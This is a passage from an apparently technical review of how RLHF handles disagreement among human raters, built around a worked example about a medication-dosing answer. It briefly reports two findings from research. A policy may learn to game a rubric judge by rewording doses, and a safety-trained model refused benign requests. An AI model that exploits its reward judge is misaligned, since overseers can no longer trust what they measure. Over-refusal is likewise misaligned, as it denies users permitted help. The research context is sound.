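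| names a dose in reply to a question about the user's own treatment | Unlicensed medical advice | Cautious, Refusal, Full |

Either definition makes the ranking unanimous if every rater follows it, because the raters already value the categories in the same order. The developers therefore can't use agreement to choose between the definitions, even though the choice determines whether Full ranks first or last.

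A definition can change the result even if many raters ignore it. Full is seven raters short of first place in the pooled order, and it would drop to last if 27 of the 60 raters switched to the second definition.

Unanimity also makes the reward more extreme. When every rater prefers one answer to another, the standard loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers' scores grows, so only penalizing large scores or stopping training early limits the gap. A policy trained on these scores would rarely give the losing answer, even if the choice of definition was arbitrary.

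### Three roles for raters

Whether developers should impose a definition depends on why they are consulting raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. Under *extension*, raters apply the developers' judgement to cases the developers have no time to assess. Under *evidence*, they provide information the developers lack about the facts or about what a community thinks. Under *authority*, they represent the public in helping to decide how the system should behave, and the developers accept the result even if they disagree.

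| Role | Suitable raters | Typical question | Is agreement between raters a good check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Yes |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | Given what you know, is this true? | Yes |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | No |
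| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | No |

Prescriptive guidelines suit extension, but they would defeat the purpose of the last two roles. If developers told a representative sample what to think, the answers would only reflect the developers' own opinion.

Coyne argues that the right role for human feedback depends on the question. For factual questions, such as whether an answer gives the correct dose of a medicine, developers should look for evidence from people who know. For offensiveness, they should find out what the community thinks. If reasonable people persistently disagree and there is no independent standard, extension or authority may be appropriate. Coyne favours extension for matters of style, since companies have a legitimate interest in how their products talk, and authority for political controversies.

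The ranking of Full combines several of these questions. Pharmacists can say whether Full's dose range is correct, and trained raters can say whether it meets the company's definition of advice. Informed people may still disagree about whether an assistant should discuss doses with the public at all. Coyne recommends separating such questions and collecting answers to each in its own way. Developers would still have to decide how much weight to give each answer. Coyne replies that an ordinary pooled reward already contains such a weighting, and that developers can ask which of the three roles should settle it.

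Raters may also disagree because nobody has told them their role. One of the 40 might call Full unlicensed advice because they expect the company's lawyers to see it that way, while one of the 60 might be giving a personal opinion. Coyne calls this problem *fragmentation* and suggests it may partly explain low agreement between raters, but doesn't test this.

### What developers have told their raters

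Developers' published accounts show that raters have had different roles, and sometimes a mixture of them. Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension because OpenAI's researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, answered raters' questions about difficult cases and chose raters partly for agreeing with their judgements. Yet they also told raters to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which could refer to company policy, community standards or the rater's own opinion. Anthropic let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, which Coyne classes as evidence. DeepMind asked raters whether a chatbot had broken specific rules, including one against offering financial advice. As with medical advice, raters have to decide where information ends and advice begins.

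OpenAI researchers described much more detailed guidelines in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024). They asked experienced raters to score responses from 1 to 7. If the policy required a refusal, a response earned a 7 when it briefly apologized and said the assistant couldn't help. Poor refusals, such as wordy ones, scored lower, and any response with disallowed content got a 1. The researchers also reviewed samples of the ratings every week to look for gaps in the instructions. These accounts date from 2022 to 2024, so developers may now instruct their raters differently.

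Mu and colleagues also give an example of raters working without enough guidance. Some raters who ranked responses about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries. The raters had apparently assumed that the user was American, which their instructions did not rule out.

### Adding context and discussing disagreements

A definition can't help much if raters imagine different users. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) proposes giving raters more context when they are unsure what they are judging, and having them discuss the item when each is sure but they disagree.

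To tell these situations apart, they ask each rater for a range of acceptable scores instead of a single score. Wide ranges indicate ambiguity. To measure disagreement, they calculate how much the ranges overlap and subtract the overlap expected by chance. On a scale from 0 to 1, suppose one rater accepts scores from 0.2 to 0.4 and another accepts 0.3 to 0.5. Half of the first range overlaps with the second, compared with 20% expected by chance, so the raters agree more than chance predicts. If the second range ran from 0.6 to 0.8, the ranges would not overlap and the raters would count as disagreeing.

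Chen and Zhang tested the method on 50 pairs of words, which people rated for similarity, and 50 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, which they rated for toxicity. Different workers rated the items under three conditions, with 25 people per task in each:

- In the first condition, they saw only the words or the comment.
- In the second, they also saw a sentence using each word, or the comment that the writer was replying to.
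- In the third, they saw extra guidelines written by small groups who had discussed their disagreements online.

Context reduced ambiguity by 21.4% for the most ambiguous word pairs and 25.7% for the most ambiguous comments. The guidelines from the discussions reduced disagreement by 22.2% for the most disputed word pairs and 11.2% for the most disputed comments. Each figure covers only five items, the top 10%. Items chosen for extreme scores also tend to get less extreme scores when new people rate them, even if nothing else changes. But guidelines did not significantly reduce ambiguity in the most ambiguous items, and context did not significantly reduce disagreement in the most disputed ones, so this tendency probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

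Giving context for every item was less successful. Average ambiguity fell, but average disagreement rose by 2.06% for word pairs and 3.54% for comments. Neither increase was significant at the researchers' 1% threshold. The researchers suggest that context can clarify a comment's setting and so reveal differences over what counts as toxic.

Context can also introduce a reading that raters would not have chosen. People found "bank" and "money" harder to compare after seeing the sentence "He sat on the bank of the river". For words with several meanings, the researchers had picked one at random, and in this case the sentence favoured the less likely one. In the worked example, telling raters that the user has just received a new prescription would make Full look like information, while telling them that the user avoids doctors would make it look riskier.

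The guidelines also had limits. One, that statements about policies rather than people are not toxic, helps with only a narrow class of comments. Another, that condescending statements are likely to be toxic, leaves raters to decide what is condescending. Applying the guidelines to every item did not significantly reduce disagreement. The researchers then simulated using each remedy only on the items that seemed to need it. Average ambiguity and disagreement both fell slightly, but not significantly.

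Even this more selective approach could lead to the wrong remedy for Full. The 60 and the 40 are each confident about how to classify it, so they would probably give narrow ranges that are far apart, and the method would send Full for discussion. But they may be confident because each group pictures a different user, in which case they need context even though nobody feels unsure. A discussion could still reveal the problem if the raters explain whom they have in mind.

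### Narrow questions and a separate rule

Developers can ask raters narrow questions about what an answer contains, instead of asking them to apply a broad category like "unlicensed advice", and then use a fixed rule to turn the replies into a score. This affects what raters report, because people report different facts when they also have to judge whether something breaks a rule.

The "rule-based rewards" that Mu and colleagues developed at OpenAI work this way, with a language model answering the questions. The method has five steps:

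1. A written policy sorts users' requests into categories and says whether the assistant should comply, refuse briefly or decline with empathy.
2. The researchers break good and bad responses down into yes-or-no statements, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's request".
3. A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true of a response.
4. A set of rules ranks combinations of statements. For a request the assistant should refuse, a polite refusal ranks above a judgemental one, and both rank above compliance.
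5. A program fits a weight to each feature so that the total reward puts sample responses in the required order.

The total reward is

ordinary reward + w_1 × φ_1 + w_2 × φ_2 + ... + w_N × φ_N

Here the ordinary reward comes from a model trained only on helpfulness ratings. Most of the features φ are the probabilities from the third step, and the rest are probabilities that a response belongs to a broader class, such as "ideal". For each pair of sample responses, the loss is

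max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse response − total reward of the better response)

This loss is zero once the better response leads by at least one point. There are only about 20 weights, so a laptop can fit them in a few minutes, and the developers can change the policy without collecting thousands of new human ratings.

Mu and colleagues compared three policies. They trained the first for helpfulness alone, the second with human safety ratings as well, and the third with rule-based rewards instead of those ratings. People then judged the responses:

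| Training | Responses without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Rule-based rewards avoided most of the unnecessary refusals that came with human ratings, though they didn't produce the safest model. Some of those refusals may have had little to do with how raters understood the guidelines. An earlier model trained on the human ratings refused every safe test request because the data contained too few examples of bad refusals. The researchers added more, but the fix may have been incomplete. The final responses were judged by researchers on the team who knew the content policy well. The results therefore show how closely the models followed that policy, and other people might have drawn the line between safe and unsafe requests differently.

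The narrow questions don't remove the need to classify the request. When the automatic system marked a request as safe to answer, human labels agreed with it only 85% of the time. The language model's skill also matters. The smallest model tested judged the yes-or-no statements correctly 44% of the time, and the largest did so 94% of the time.

### From rules to rubrics

Rule-based rewards use the same few sets of statements for many requests. More recent methods often use a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for each prompt and checked one by one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual design, in which criteria have positive weights for desirable features and negative weights for undesirable ones. A language model checks whether each criterion is met, and a program combines the results into a reward between 0 and 1. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025)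 points out that training on problems with a single checkable answer is the special case of one criterion with a weight of one. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), cites a study in which combining these answer checks with rubrics for open-ended questions worked better than using either alone.

The developers could write this rubric for the question about blood-pressure medicine:

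| Criterion | Weight | Full | Cautious | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives relevant health information | 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Refers the user to a doctor | 1 | No | Yes | No |
| Names a dose | w | Yes | No | No |
| **Total before rescaling** | | 2 + w | 3 | 0 |

Even if all 100 raters agreed on every yes and no in this table, Full's rank would still depend on w. Full comes first if w is above 1, second if w is between −2 and 1, and last if w is below −2. The raters no longer have to decide whether Full is unlicensed advice, but whoever sets w effectively decides it for them.

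Rubrics can also make a small classification error more serious. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) explains that a judge's mistakes only add noise when developers evaluate a fixed set of responses, but training rewards the policy for exploiting a systematic mistake. If the judge recognises "10 mg" as a dose but not "two of your usual tablets", a policy penalised for naming doses may learn to use the second wording. The paper proposes checking criteria that have a definite answer with ordinary programs and the rest with a language model.

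### How often experts agree on a single criterion

Narrow criteria can improve consistency, although some of the evidence concerns AI judges rather than people. In *RubricsTree* (2026), an automated judge of personal health assistants used yes-or-no criteria arranged in a tree. It agreed with a panel of six experts at a Cohen's kappa of 0.787, compared with 0.431 for a judge that used general principles. This result doesn't show that the experts agreed more with one another.

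*Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) compared doctors with two AI systems using case-specific rubrics and broader ratings. In ten scenarios, two actors separately played the patient, so the researchers could check whether the three ranked in the same order each time. The case-specific rubrics gave more repeatable rankings than several of the broader ratings. However, the patient and doctor can say different things in each consultation, so the comparison doesn't isolate how assessors interpret the criteria.

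A coarser scale may also account for some of the improvement. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which finer ratings varied more between raters than yes-or-no labels did. Two people who would score an answer 6 and 8 for safety may both say yes when asked if it is safe.

The most direct evidence comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether AI responses met particular criteria. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people answering at random at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases. This puts the physicians' kappa, roughly calculated, a little under 0.4. The hate speech raters with detailed guidelines reached 0.78, though their task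 was very different.

Changing the criteria might not have helped much. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the criterion explained only about 4% to 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. They used three AI models to sort the criteria by type and found slightly more disagreement on those that asked for a value judgement. But criterion type and the other wording and length measures they tested explained only about 1% of the variation combined.

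Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the prompt was ambiguous or left out context, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain and 13.4% where there was medical uncertainty but no missing information. They apparently had little trouble agreeing on how an assistant should handle a question that medicine can't answer, but they disagreed more when they didn't know enough about the patient. For the question about blood-pressure medicine, saying whether the user has a current prescription may therefore help more than refining a criterion about "appropriate" dosing information.

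But the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and nobody tested whether supplying the missing information improved agreement. No physician judged the same case twice, so it's unclear how much of the disagreement came from individual physicians being inconsistent.

### Who decides what the categories mean

One objection to all these remedies is that they move the dispute from the raters to the people who write the definitions, choose the context or set the weights. The worked example supports this objection, because the 60 and the 40 disagree about whether dosing information counts as advice, and the developers can produce a unanimous ranking for either side by choosing a definition. High agreement afterwards shows only that raters followed the definition, and they might have chosen a different one.

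The people who write the categories don't always agree with one another either. In *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), three experts voted on each proposed criterion for judging medical consultations. A criterion needed only two approvals, so one that an expert rejected could still become part of the standard. The team used the experts' comments to revise the criteria it kept, then merged similar ones. Criteria can also vary by country, since an answer that counts as unlicensed advice under one country's rules might be allowed elsewhere. The physicians who helped write the rubrics for *ClinConsensus* (2026), a test of Chinese medical AI systems, took account of local practice, and the shared criteria included compliance with local regulations.

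Röttger and colleagues reply that written guidelines at least make the chosen view visible, so that people can examine and challenge it. This is an advantage over letting each rater apply a private definition. A patients' group could argue that the assistant should state usual dose ranges, and a medical regulator could argue that it shouldn't. Both arguments would be harder to make if the only record were 300 comparisons. Rubrics also separate the facts from the weights, so critics of the example above could accept every yes-or-no answer and still dispute the value of w.

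But people can examine guidelines only if they have access to them. Röttger and colleagues mention that the public learned about 300 pages of Facebook's moderation guidelines in 2021 because a whistleblower shared them. Publishing a policy may not be enough if the weights or the judge's instructions remain secret, because these also affect which answers win. People who can read a policy may still have no way to change it.

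Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant stakeholders have already discussed and agreed on the policy, and they don't cover how to design that process. For the medical assistant, this would mean first settling the question that divides the raters. Coyne's three roles suggest ways to do so. If the company regards the definition as its own product decision, it can write one, use raters to apply it and take responsibility for the result. If it wants the public to decide, it needs a representative group to debate the definition itself, and it must be willing to accept an answer it dislikes. Coyne warns against claiming to let the public decide while the company makes the decision itself, since the company could then appear to share responsibility with its raters while keeping control.

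Whoever chooses the definition, developers should keep some descriptive ratings from before it existed. Under either definition in the worked example, the training data would show all 100 raters agreeing, and a later reviewer could not tell that 40 or 60 of them, depending on the definition, had originally classified Full differently.

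## Reward models that keep the differing descriptions

Developers who don't want to impose a definition can leave the disagreement in the data and build a reward model that represents it. Some methods require only a record of who gave each label, while others require several labels per response or the category each rater had in mind.

### Inferring a true label and each rater's errors

In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed one of the oldest models of disagreement, which tries to remove it by estimating patients' true responses from recorded answers. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls their model a workhorse of crowdsourcing. The model assumes that every item has one true category, and gives each rater a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often they apply each label to items in each true category.

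Nobody knows the true categories at the start, so the algorithm estimates them and the error rates in turn. *DAiSEE* (2016), which used the method to label video clips for boredom and engagement, lists four steps:

1. Estimate the most likely category of each item from everyone's labels.
2. Calculate each rater's error rates, treating those categories as correct.
3. Estimate the categories again, taking the error rates into account.
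4. Repeat the second and third steps until the error rates are low enough or a set number of rounds is over.

In the third step, the probability that an item's true category is k is proportional to

π_k × product over raters of φ(label given by the rater, if the truth is k)

Here π_k is the overall share of items in category k, and φ comes from the rater's confusion matrix. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) notes that the model does not account for item difficulty.

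Suppose the 100 raters in the blood-pressure example label 20 answers as "information" or "advice". They all agree that five are information and five are advice. The other ten are dosing answers like Full, which the same 60 raters call information and the other 40 call advice. The first step uses the majority label, so 15 answers count as information. In the second step, the 60 therefore have no errors, while the 40 have mislabelled ten of the 15 information answers, an error rate of 67%. In the third step, Full could only be advice if all 60 raters had made an error that, by the second step's estimate, none of them ever makes. The algorithm therefore assigns a probability of 100% to Full being information.

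A 60–40 split has become a certainty, and the 40 careful raters in the minority look unreliable. A developer might then exclude them, as the DAiSEE team did with annotators it considered bad, which would make Full the unanimous first choice.

The method also assumes that raters err independently given the true category. The 40 break this assumption because they all "err" on the same ten answers. If their mistakes were independent, different raters would err on different answers, so a developer who finds a shared pattern like this has reason to suspect a shared description. The assumption of one true label is much more reasonable for a question with a definite answer, such as whether a reply names a dose.

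### A separate truth for each group

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, relax that assumption by giving each item one true label per group of raters. Their model describes how each label arises:

1. Each group has its own true label for each item.
2. For each item, a rater either answers properly or "spams". The probability of a proper answer measures the rater's competence.
3. A rater who answers properly gives their group's true label. One who spams picks a label according to a personal habit that ignores the item.

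The program takes only the labels and each rater's group as input. From these, it infers the true labels, the raters' competence and their spamming habits. "Spam" here means any departure from the group's label, including an honest disagreement.

Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated data with 150 raters, 20% of them in a minority group, and five labels for each of 500 items. As they made the groups disagree about more items, older methods, including Dawid and Skene's, became less accurate about the minority's labels. NUTMEG recovered most of those labels, with little loss of accuracy for the majority. Its estimates of raters' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a similar model that assumes one correct label per item.

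Small groups need many more labels per item. When the minority made up 30% of raters, five labels per item gave 92% accuracy on its views. When it made up 10%, even 15 labels per item did not reach that accuracy. With five randomly chosen raters per item, 59% of items would have no rater from a 10% minority.

The researchers then used real ratings of politeness and offensiveness, grouping raters by gender, age, race or education. Text classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's politeness ratings better than classifiers trained on majority votes or on every individual's labels. For offensiveness, the training methods did not differ significantly. In the offensiveness data, Ivey and colleagues found that some raters objected to encouraging remarks with vulgar words, while others excused unkind remarks that might be sarcastic. These seem to be differences in how people read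 a remark, and they apparently cut across the demographic groups.

The raters of Full could have the same problem. If 60% of pharmacists and 60% of everyone else label Full as "information", NUTMEG will infer that both groups consider it information and treat the other labels as spam.

Developers could instead group raters by their labels. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) do this in *Beyond Majority Voting* using only anonymous rater IDs. They calculate Cohen's kappa for each pair of raters on the items both have labelled, convert it to a distance (one minus kappa) and run a standard clustering algorithm. In the 20-answer example, two raters from the same side have a kappa of 1 and two from opposite sides have a kappa of 0.2, so the 60 and the 40 would be easy to separate.

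Belay and colleagues report that, across 40 datasets in 18 languages, modelling clusters worked better than using majority votes or modelling each rater. But they scored the results against majority-vote labels, so correctly predicting a minority's view would count as an error. They also set the number of clusters to the smallest number of raters on any item, which may be unrelated to the number of viewpoints.

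### Scoring a response with a distribution

Developers often don't know who gave each label. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved that pooled rewards follow Borda scores, proposed *distributional preference learning* for this situation. The method trains a reward model on ordinary comparisons, but the model predicts a range of possible scores for each response. The spread of these scores represents hidden context, including the raters' different descriptions, and would remain even with unlimited data.

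In the *mean-and-variance* version, each response's score follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. When a rater prefers A to B, the loss is

−log Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. In the *categorical* version, the model assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a score drawn for A beats one drawn for B, with a tie counting as half.

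To compare the two versions on the worked example, suppose every rater values health information at 3, a cautious answer at 2, a refusal at 1 and unlicensed advice at 0. A categorical model can represent Full exactly by giving it a 60% probability of scoring 3 and a 40% probability of scoring 0. If it also gives Cautious a score of 2 and Refusal a score of 1, each with 100% probability, it reproduces all three preference shares, which no set of single scores could do.

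The mean-and-variance model can come close only with strange parameter values. If Cautious and Refusal have means of 2 and 1 and almost no variance, Full needs a mean of about 14.7 and a standard deviation of about 50. The model then predicts that 60% prefer Full to Cautious and 61% prefer it to Refusal. It also ranks Full first by mean, although Full's average value to the raters is only 1.8. A normal distribution is symmetrical, so an answer that wins most comparisons must have the higher mean, even if those who reject it dislike it intensely.

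*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that human ratings often gather in clusters or at opposite extremes instead of scattering around an average. The paper's reward model can predict a distribution with several peaks, and it did so more often for responses that divided raters.

### Measuring hidden context and avoiding risk

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proposed a measure of how much hidden context matters in a dataset:

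r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within a response)

An r² near 1 means the text explains nearly all the variation in scores. With the values above, r² for the three medical answers is only about 0.21, because Full's two possible scores are far apart.

On the HH-RLHF comparisons, the mean-and-variance model had an r² of 0.89 for helpfulness alone and 0.77 for harmlessness alone. On the mixture, with no record of which criterion raters had used, its r² fell to 0.53. The categorical model's r² also fell, from 0.63 for helpfulness and 0.53 for harmlessness to 0.41 for the mixture. Developers can therefore use r² to compare datasets, but only with the same type of model, since 0.53 was the mean-and-variance model's result for the mixture and the categorical model's result for harmlessness. They also can't tell from r² whether the hidden context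 is a description, a value or random error.

The researchers then looked at prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained on the mixture sometimes preferred the harmful answer because it looked helpful. Predicting a distribution didn't solve this by itself, but scoring each response by the low end of its distribution made the models prefer harmful answers less often, with little or no loss of accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons.

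This cautious scoring would put Full below Refusal, as the 40 did, because every score in the lowest 40% of Full's distribution is 0. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the score that only 1% of the distribution falls below, so two raters in 100 who saw Full as unlicensed advice could be enough to put it last. That may be sensible for a dangerous request, but it lets a few raters with unusual readings suppress an answer nearly everyone finds useful.

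### Adding anchors to the scale

Comparisons alone do not determine the scale of a distributional reward. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that predicted preferences stay the same if a constant is added to every mean, or if all the means and standard deviations are multiplied by the same positive number. They fix the scale by adding two labels to each response, one recording whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and the other whether it exceeds a high one.

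If the thresholds are τ_1 and τ_2, and shares q_1 and q_2 of judgements put a response above them, then

σ = (τ_2 − τ_1) / (z_1 − z_2) and μ = τ_1 + σ × z_1

where z_1 and z_2 are the points at which Φ equals q_1 and q_2. For example, if 84% of judgements put a response above 1 and 50% put it above 2, its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is about 1.

This calculation fails for Full. The same 60% of raters put Full above both thresholds, 0.5 and 2.5, so z_1 equals z_2 and the formula divides by zero. The proof rules this out by assuming a normal distribution, but it can happen when raters split sharply over how to describe an answer.

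Fang and colleagues took their anchor labels from an existing reward model or from AI judges. In one set of tests, they trained 3-billion-parameter models on MultiPref. On a general benchmark, a Bradley-Terry model scored 71.7%, an unanchored normal model 73.2%, and the anchored versions between 78% and 83%. On a second benchmark, one anchored version scored 58.2%, below the Bradley-Terry model's 59.3%. The anchors may have helped by adding information about quality from the existing reward model or AI judges. The ambiguity that Fang and colleagues proved can't explain the gain in accuracy on its own, because shifting or stretching the scale doesn't change which response has the higher mean.

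They also trained policies, which most research on distributional rewards has not done. Policies trained with anchored rewards kept performing well, while those trained with the unanchored normal model soon got worse because they exploited errors in the reward. They evaluated the results with a separate reward model that gives a single score, so the experiment doesn't show whether the policies served people who disagreed.

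### Detecting contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models are overconfident about answers that raters disagree about, and built distributional models that use more of what raters reported. For MultiPref, they count a difference in reward of less than 0.5 as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and more than 1.5 as a significant one. They train a mean-and-variance model to match the share of raters who chose each option. During training, the model also allows for correlation between the two responses' rewards, because raters who like one response tend to like a similar one.

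Another model, trained for HelpSteer2, predicts what share of raters would give a response each score from 1 to 5. A response counts as divisive if the model gives high probabilities to both 1 and 5.

| Model | Contested pairs, MultiPref | Contested pairs, HelpSteer2 | Preferred response, MultiPref | Preferred response, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single-score model they trained | 0.458 | 0.489 | 66.3% | 68.3% |
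| Siththaranjan and colleagues' mean-and-variance loss | 0.549 | 0.573 | 53.3% | 57.4% |
| New mean-and-variance model | 0.615 | 0.582 | 66.4% | 68.4% |
| Model of scores from 1 to 5 | n/a | 0.648 | n/a | 65.9% |

The contested-pair columns give AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5. On each dataset, the best distributional model beat the best single-score model by about 0.16. The new mean-and-variance model achieved this gain without predicting people's choices less accurately. Even so, an AUROC of 0.648 means the model ranks a contested pair as more divisive than an uncontested one only about 65% of the time.

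Zhang and colleagues ran the score-based model on WildBench, a benchmark in which an AI judge scores answers to real users' requests, and checked the 50 prompts the model rated most divisive. In 21, some systems complied and others refused, and the judge always preferred the complying answer. In another eight, the request was ambiguous. At least one system asked for clarification in six of these, and the answer that did so lost in five. The model can therefore help developers find prompts that need a closer look, though people still have to work out why the answers are divisive. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing contested examples from RLHF or treating them differently, but they did not train a policy this way.

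### Rewards for particular raters

If developers know who gave each rating, they can predict a score for each rater. Xu and Jurgens describe two common designs. In one, all raters share a network that reads the text, and each has a separate output layer. In the other, the model represents each rater as a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and combines it with the representation of the text. Embeddings suit large projects better because the model can use labels from similar raters to help predict the scores of raters who gave few labels.

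*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses a related method called LoRe. It learns a small number of reward functions shared by all raters, and gives each rater non-negative weights on those functions that add up to one. Training fits the functions and weights together by minimising the usual Bradley-Terry loss. Two functions would be enough for the worked example, one scoring Full, Cautious and Refusal as 3, 2 and 1 and the other as 0, 2 and 1. The 60 raters would have all their weight on the first function, and the 40 would have all theirs on the second.

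This reproduces every ranking but can't show whether the 40 dislike dosing information or see Full as unlicensed advice.

Per-rater methods also need enough data from each person. *PEBS* (2026) adjusts a pooled reward model's scores for individual raters in PRISM. It requires at least six scores per person, which 1,394 participants had. Before any adjustment, the pooled model correctly predicted 64% of the choices made by people whose data it had not been trained on. An adjustment that only shifts or stretches a rater's scores can correct for someone who always uses high numbers, but it can't move Full from first place to last. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on pairs of responses that are equally good in general and differ only in how well they suit a particular user. It reports that current reward models perform poorly on these pairs.

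Having one reward per group requires less data from each person. But *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) notes that such methods usually rely on stable, coherent groups, even though people's preferences may shift and their group membership may be unclear. For example, a rater who sees Full as advice may see the next dosing answer as information.

### Rewards for a stated context

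Another approach is to make the reward depend on the situation the rater had in mind. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, write the value of response y to prompt x as

u(x, y) = sum over z of p(z given x) × u(x, z, y)

Each z is a possible context, such as the user being a doctor. The model estimates which contexts are likely, then scores the response in each.

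To test the second step, they had GPT-4 Turbo generate more than 20,000 examples in which the preferred response depends entirely on the context. One prompt is a request for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The preferred essay for a student preparing for a nutrition class differs from the one for a student entering a business competition. In a small check, people agreed with at least 95% of the intended preferences.

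Without the context, every model scored about 50%. When the context was a short criterion, an ordinary reward model got 86.7% right, and 98.5% after training on similar examples. When the context was a description of the user's situation, the figures were 74.9% and 96.2%. But models sometimes ignored the context. On one dataset, the newly trained model still agreed with people's ordinary preferences in 51.8% of cases when instructed to prefer bad responses. Ideally, that figure would be near zero.

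Inferring the context was harder. For 1,000 real comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, GPT-4 wrote a likely context after reading the prompt and both responses. This raised the trained model's accuracy only from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 also saw which response the user had preferred, accuracy reached 90.9%, but the context could then have revealed the user's choice.

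Pitis and colleagues had more success inferring a lasting user profile from past choices. The model's choices matched those of simulated users 52.8% of the time with no profile, 76.2% with a profile inferred from 32 choices, and 80.3% with the true profile. The study used only five profiles, all generated by a language model, and real users may be less predictable.

For the medical assistant, this method would help if raters disagree about Full because they imagine different users. It would help less if they imagine the same user and situation but disagree about what counts as advice, because context in this model is part of the request, not part of how each rater reads the response.

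### Protecting the worst-off group

Developers who have a reward function for each group still need a rule for training one policy. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) tries to maximise the reward of whichever group does worst. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) explains that MaxMin-RLHF first learns a mixture of reward functions by alternating between two steps, as Dawid and Skene's algorithm does. It estimates which reward function best explains each person's choices, then refits the functions.

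In the worked example, the lowest group reward is 0 for Full, 2 for Cautious and 1 for Refusal, so the method chooses Cautious. The group with the harshest description effectively gets a veto. The method would still choose Cautious if 99 raters saw Full as information and only one saw it as unlicensed advice, provided that rater counted as a separate group.

This result also depends on how the groups' scores are set relative to each other. Adding 5 to every score for the 40 raters changes none of their predicted choices. But their scores for Full, Cautious and Refusal become 5, 7 and 6, and the lowest group reward for each becomes 3, 2 and 1, so the same method would choose Full. Developers therefore need to put the groups' scores on a common scale first, but they can't learn how from comparisons.

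MaxMin-RLHF can also fail to protect small groups. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) found that MaxMin-RLHF produced worse responses for a minority as its share of the data shrank, probably because there were fewer comparisons from which to learn that group's reward.

A similar method, Group Robust Preference Optimization, minimises the largest training loss of any group. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that a group with a smaller loss can still be far from its own best result. Suppose one group's loss is 0.6 and can't go any lower, while another's is 0.5 and could fall to 0.1. Lowering the second group's loss would leave the largest loss at 0.6, so the method's objective doesn't reward it.

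*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) found in a controlled test that a single averaged objective systematically served minority preference groups worse. It recommends preserving the differences between groups during reward learning. The test used fixed groups and changed only the reward-learning stage, so it doesn't show how a fully trained policy would behave.

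A policy that protects every group may still give only one kind of answer. Chua and colleagues warn that methods designed for diverse preferences can reduce several acceptable answers to a single target. In the worked example, MaxMin-RLHF would train the policy towards Cautious every time, even if many of the 40 would accept Full with a referral to a doctor.

### A reward that depends on the description

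None of these methods explicitly separates how raters describe a response from how they value that description. A reward that does so could take this form:

r(y) = sum over c of p(c given y) × v(c)

Here p(c given y) is the probability that a rater puts response y under description c, and v(c) is the value of that description. With the values stipulated above, Full scores

0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.8

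Cautious scores 2 and Refusal scores 1, so the order is Cautious, Full, Refusal, as in the ordinary fit. Full ranks above Cautious when the probability of "health information" exceeds two thirds.

To build this reward, developers would ask raters to choose a category for each response before ranking anything. They would train a classifier to predict the share of raters who would choose each category, and separately ask people how much they value each category. The reward model would then multiply each category's predicted share by its value and add up the results.

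The separation helps when the reward has to generalise, as with the earlier question about which strengths a tablet comes in. A good classifier would predict that every rater would label a specific answer as health information, so the answer would score 3, while a general referral to a doctor would score 2. Developers could also adopt a new definition of medical advice by changing p, without asking people about their values again.

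### Finding the values

Rankings alone don't fix the values, and the order of the answers depends on them. Full overtakes Cautious when

p("information") > (v(cautious) − v(advice)) / (v(information) − v(advice))

This threshold is two thirds on the scale of 3, 2, 1 and 0. It falls to one half with values of 10, 5, 2 and 0, which fit the same rankings, so Full would then come first.

Developers could measure the values by offering raters gambles. They could ask whether a rater would prefer a cautious answer for certain or a gamble, at stated odds, between health information and unlicensed medical advice. If the rater is indifferent when the chance of health information is two thirds, a cautious answer lies two thirds of the way up their scale from advice to information. This method assumes that raters answer such unusual questions consistently and that "unlicensed medical advice" means roughly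 the same thing to all of them.

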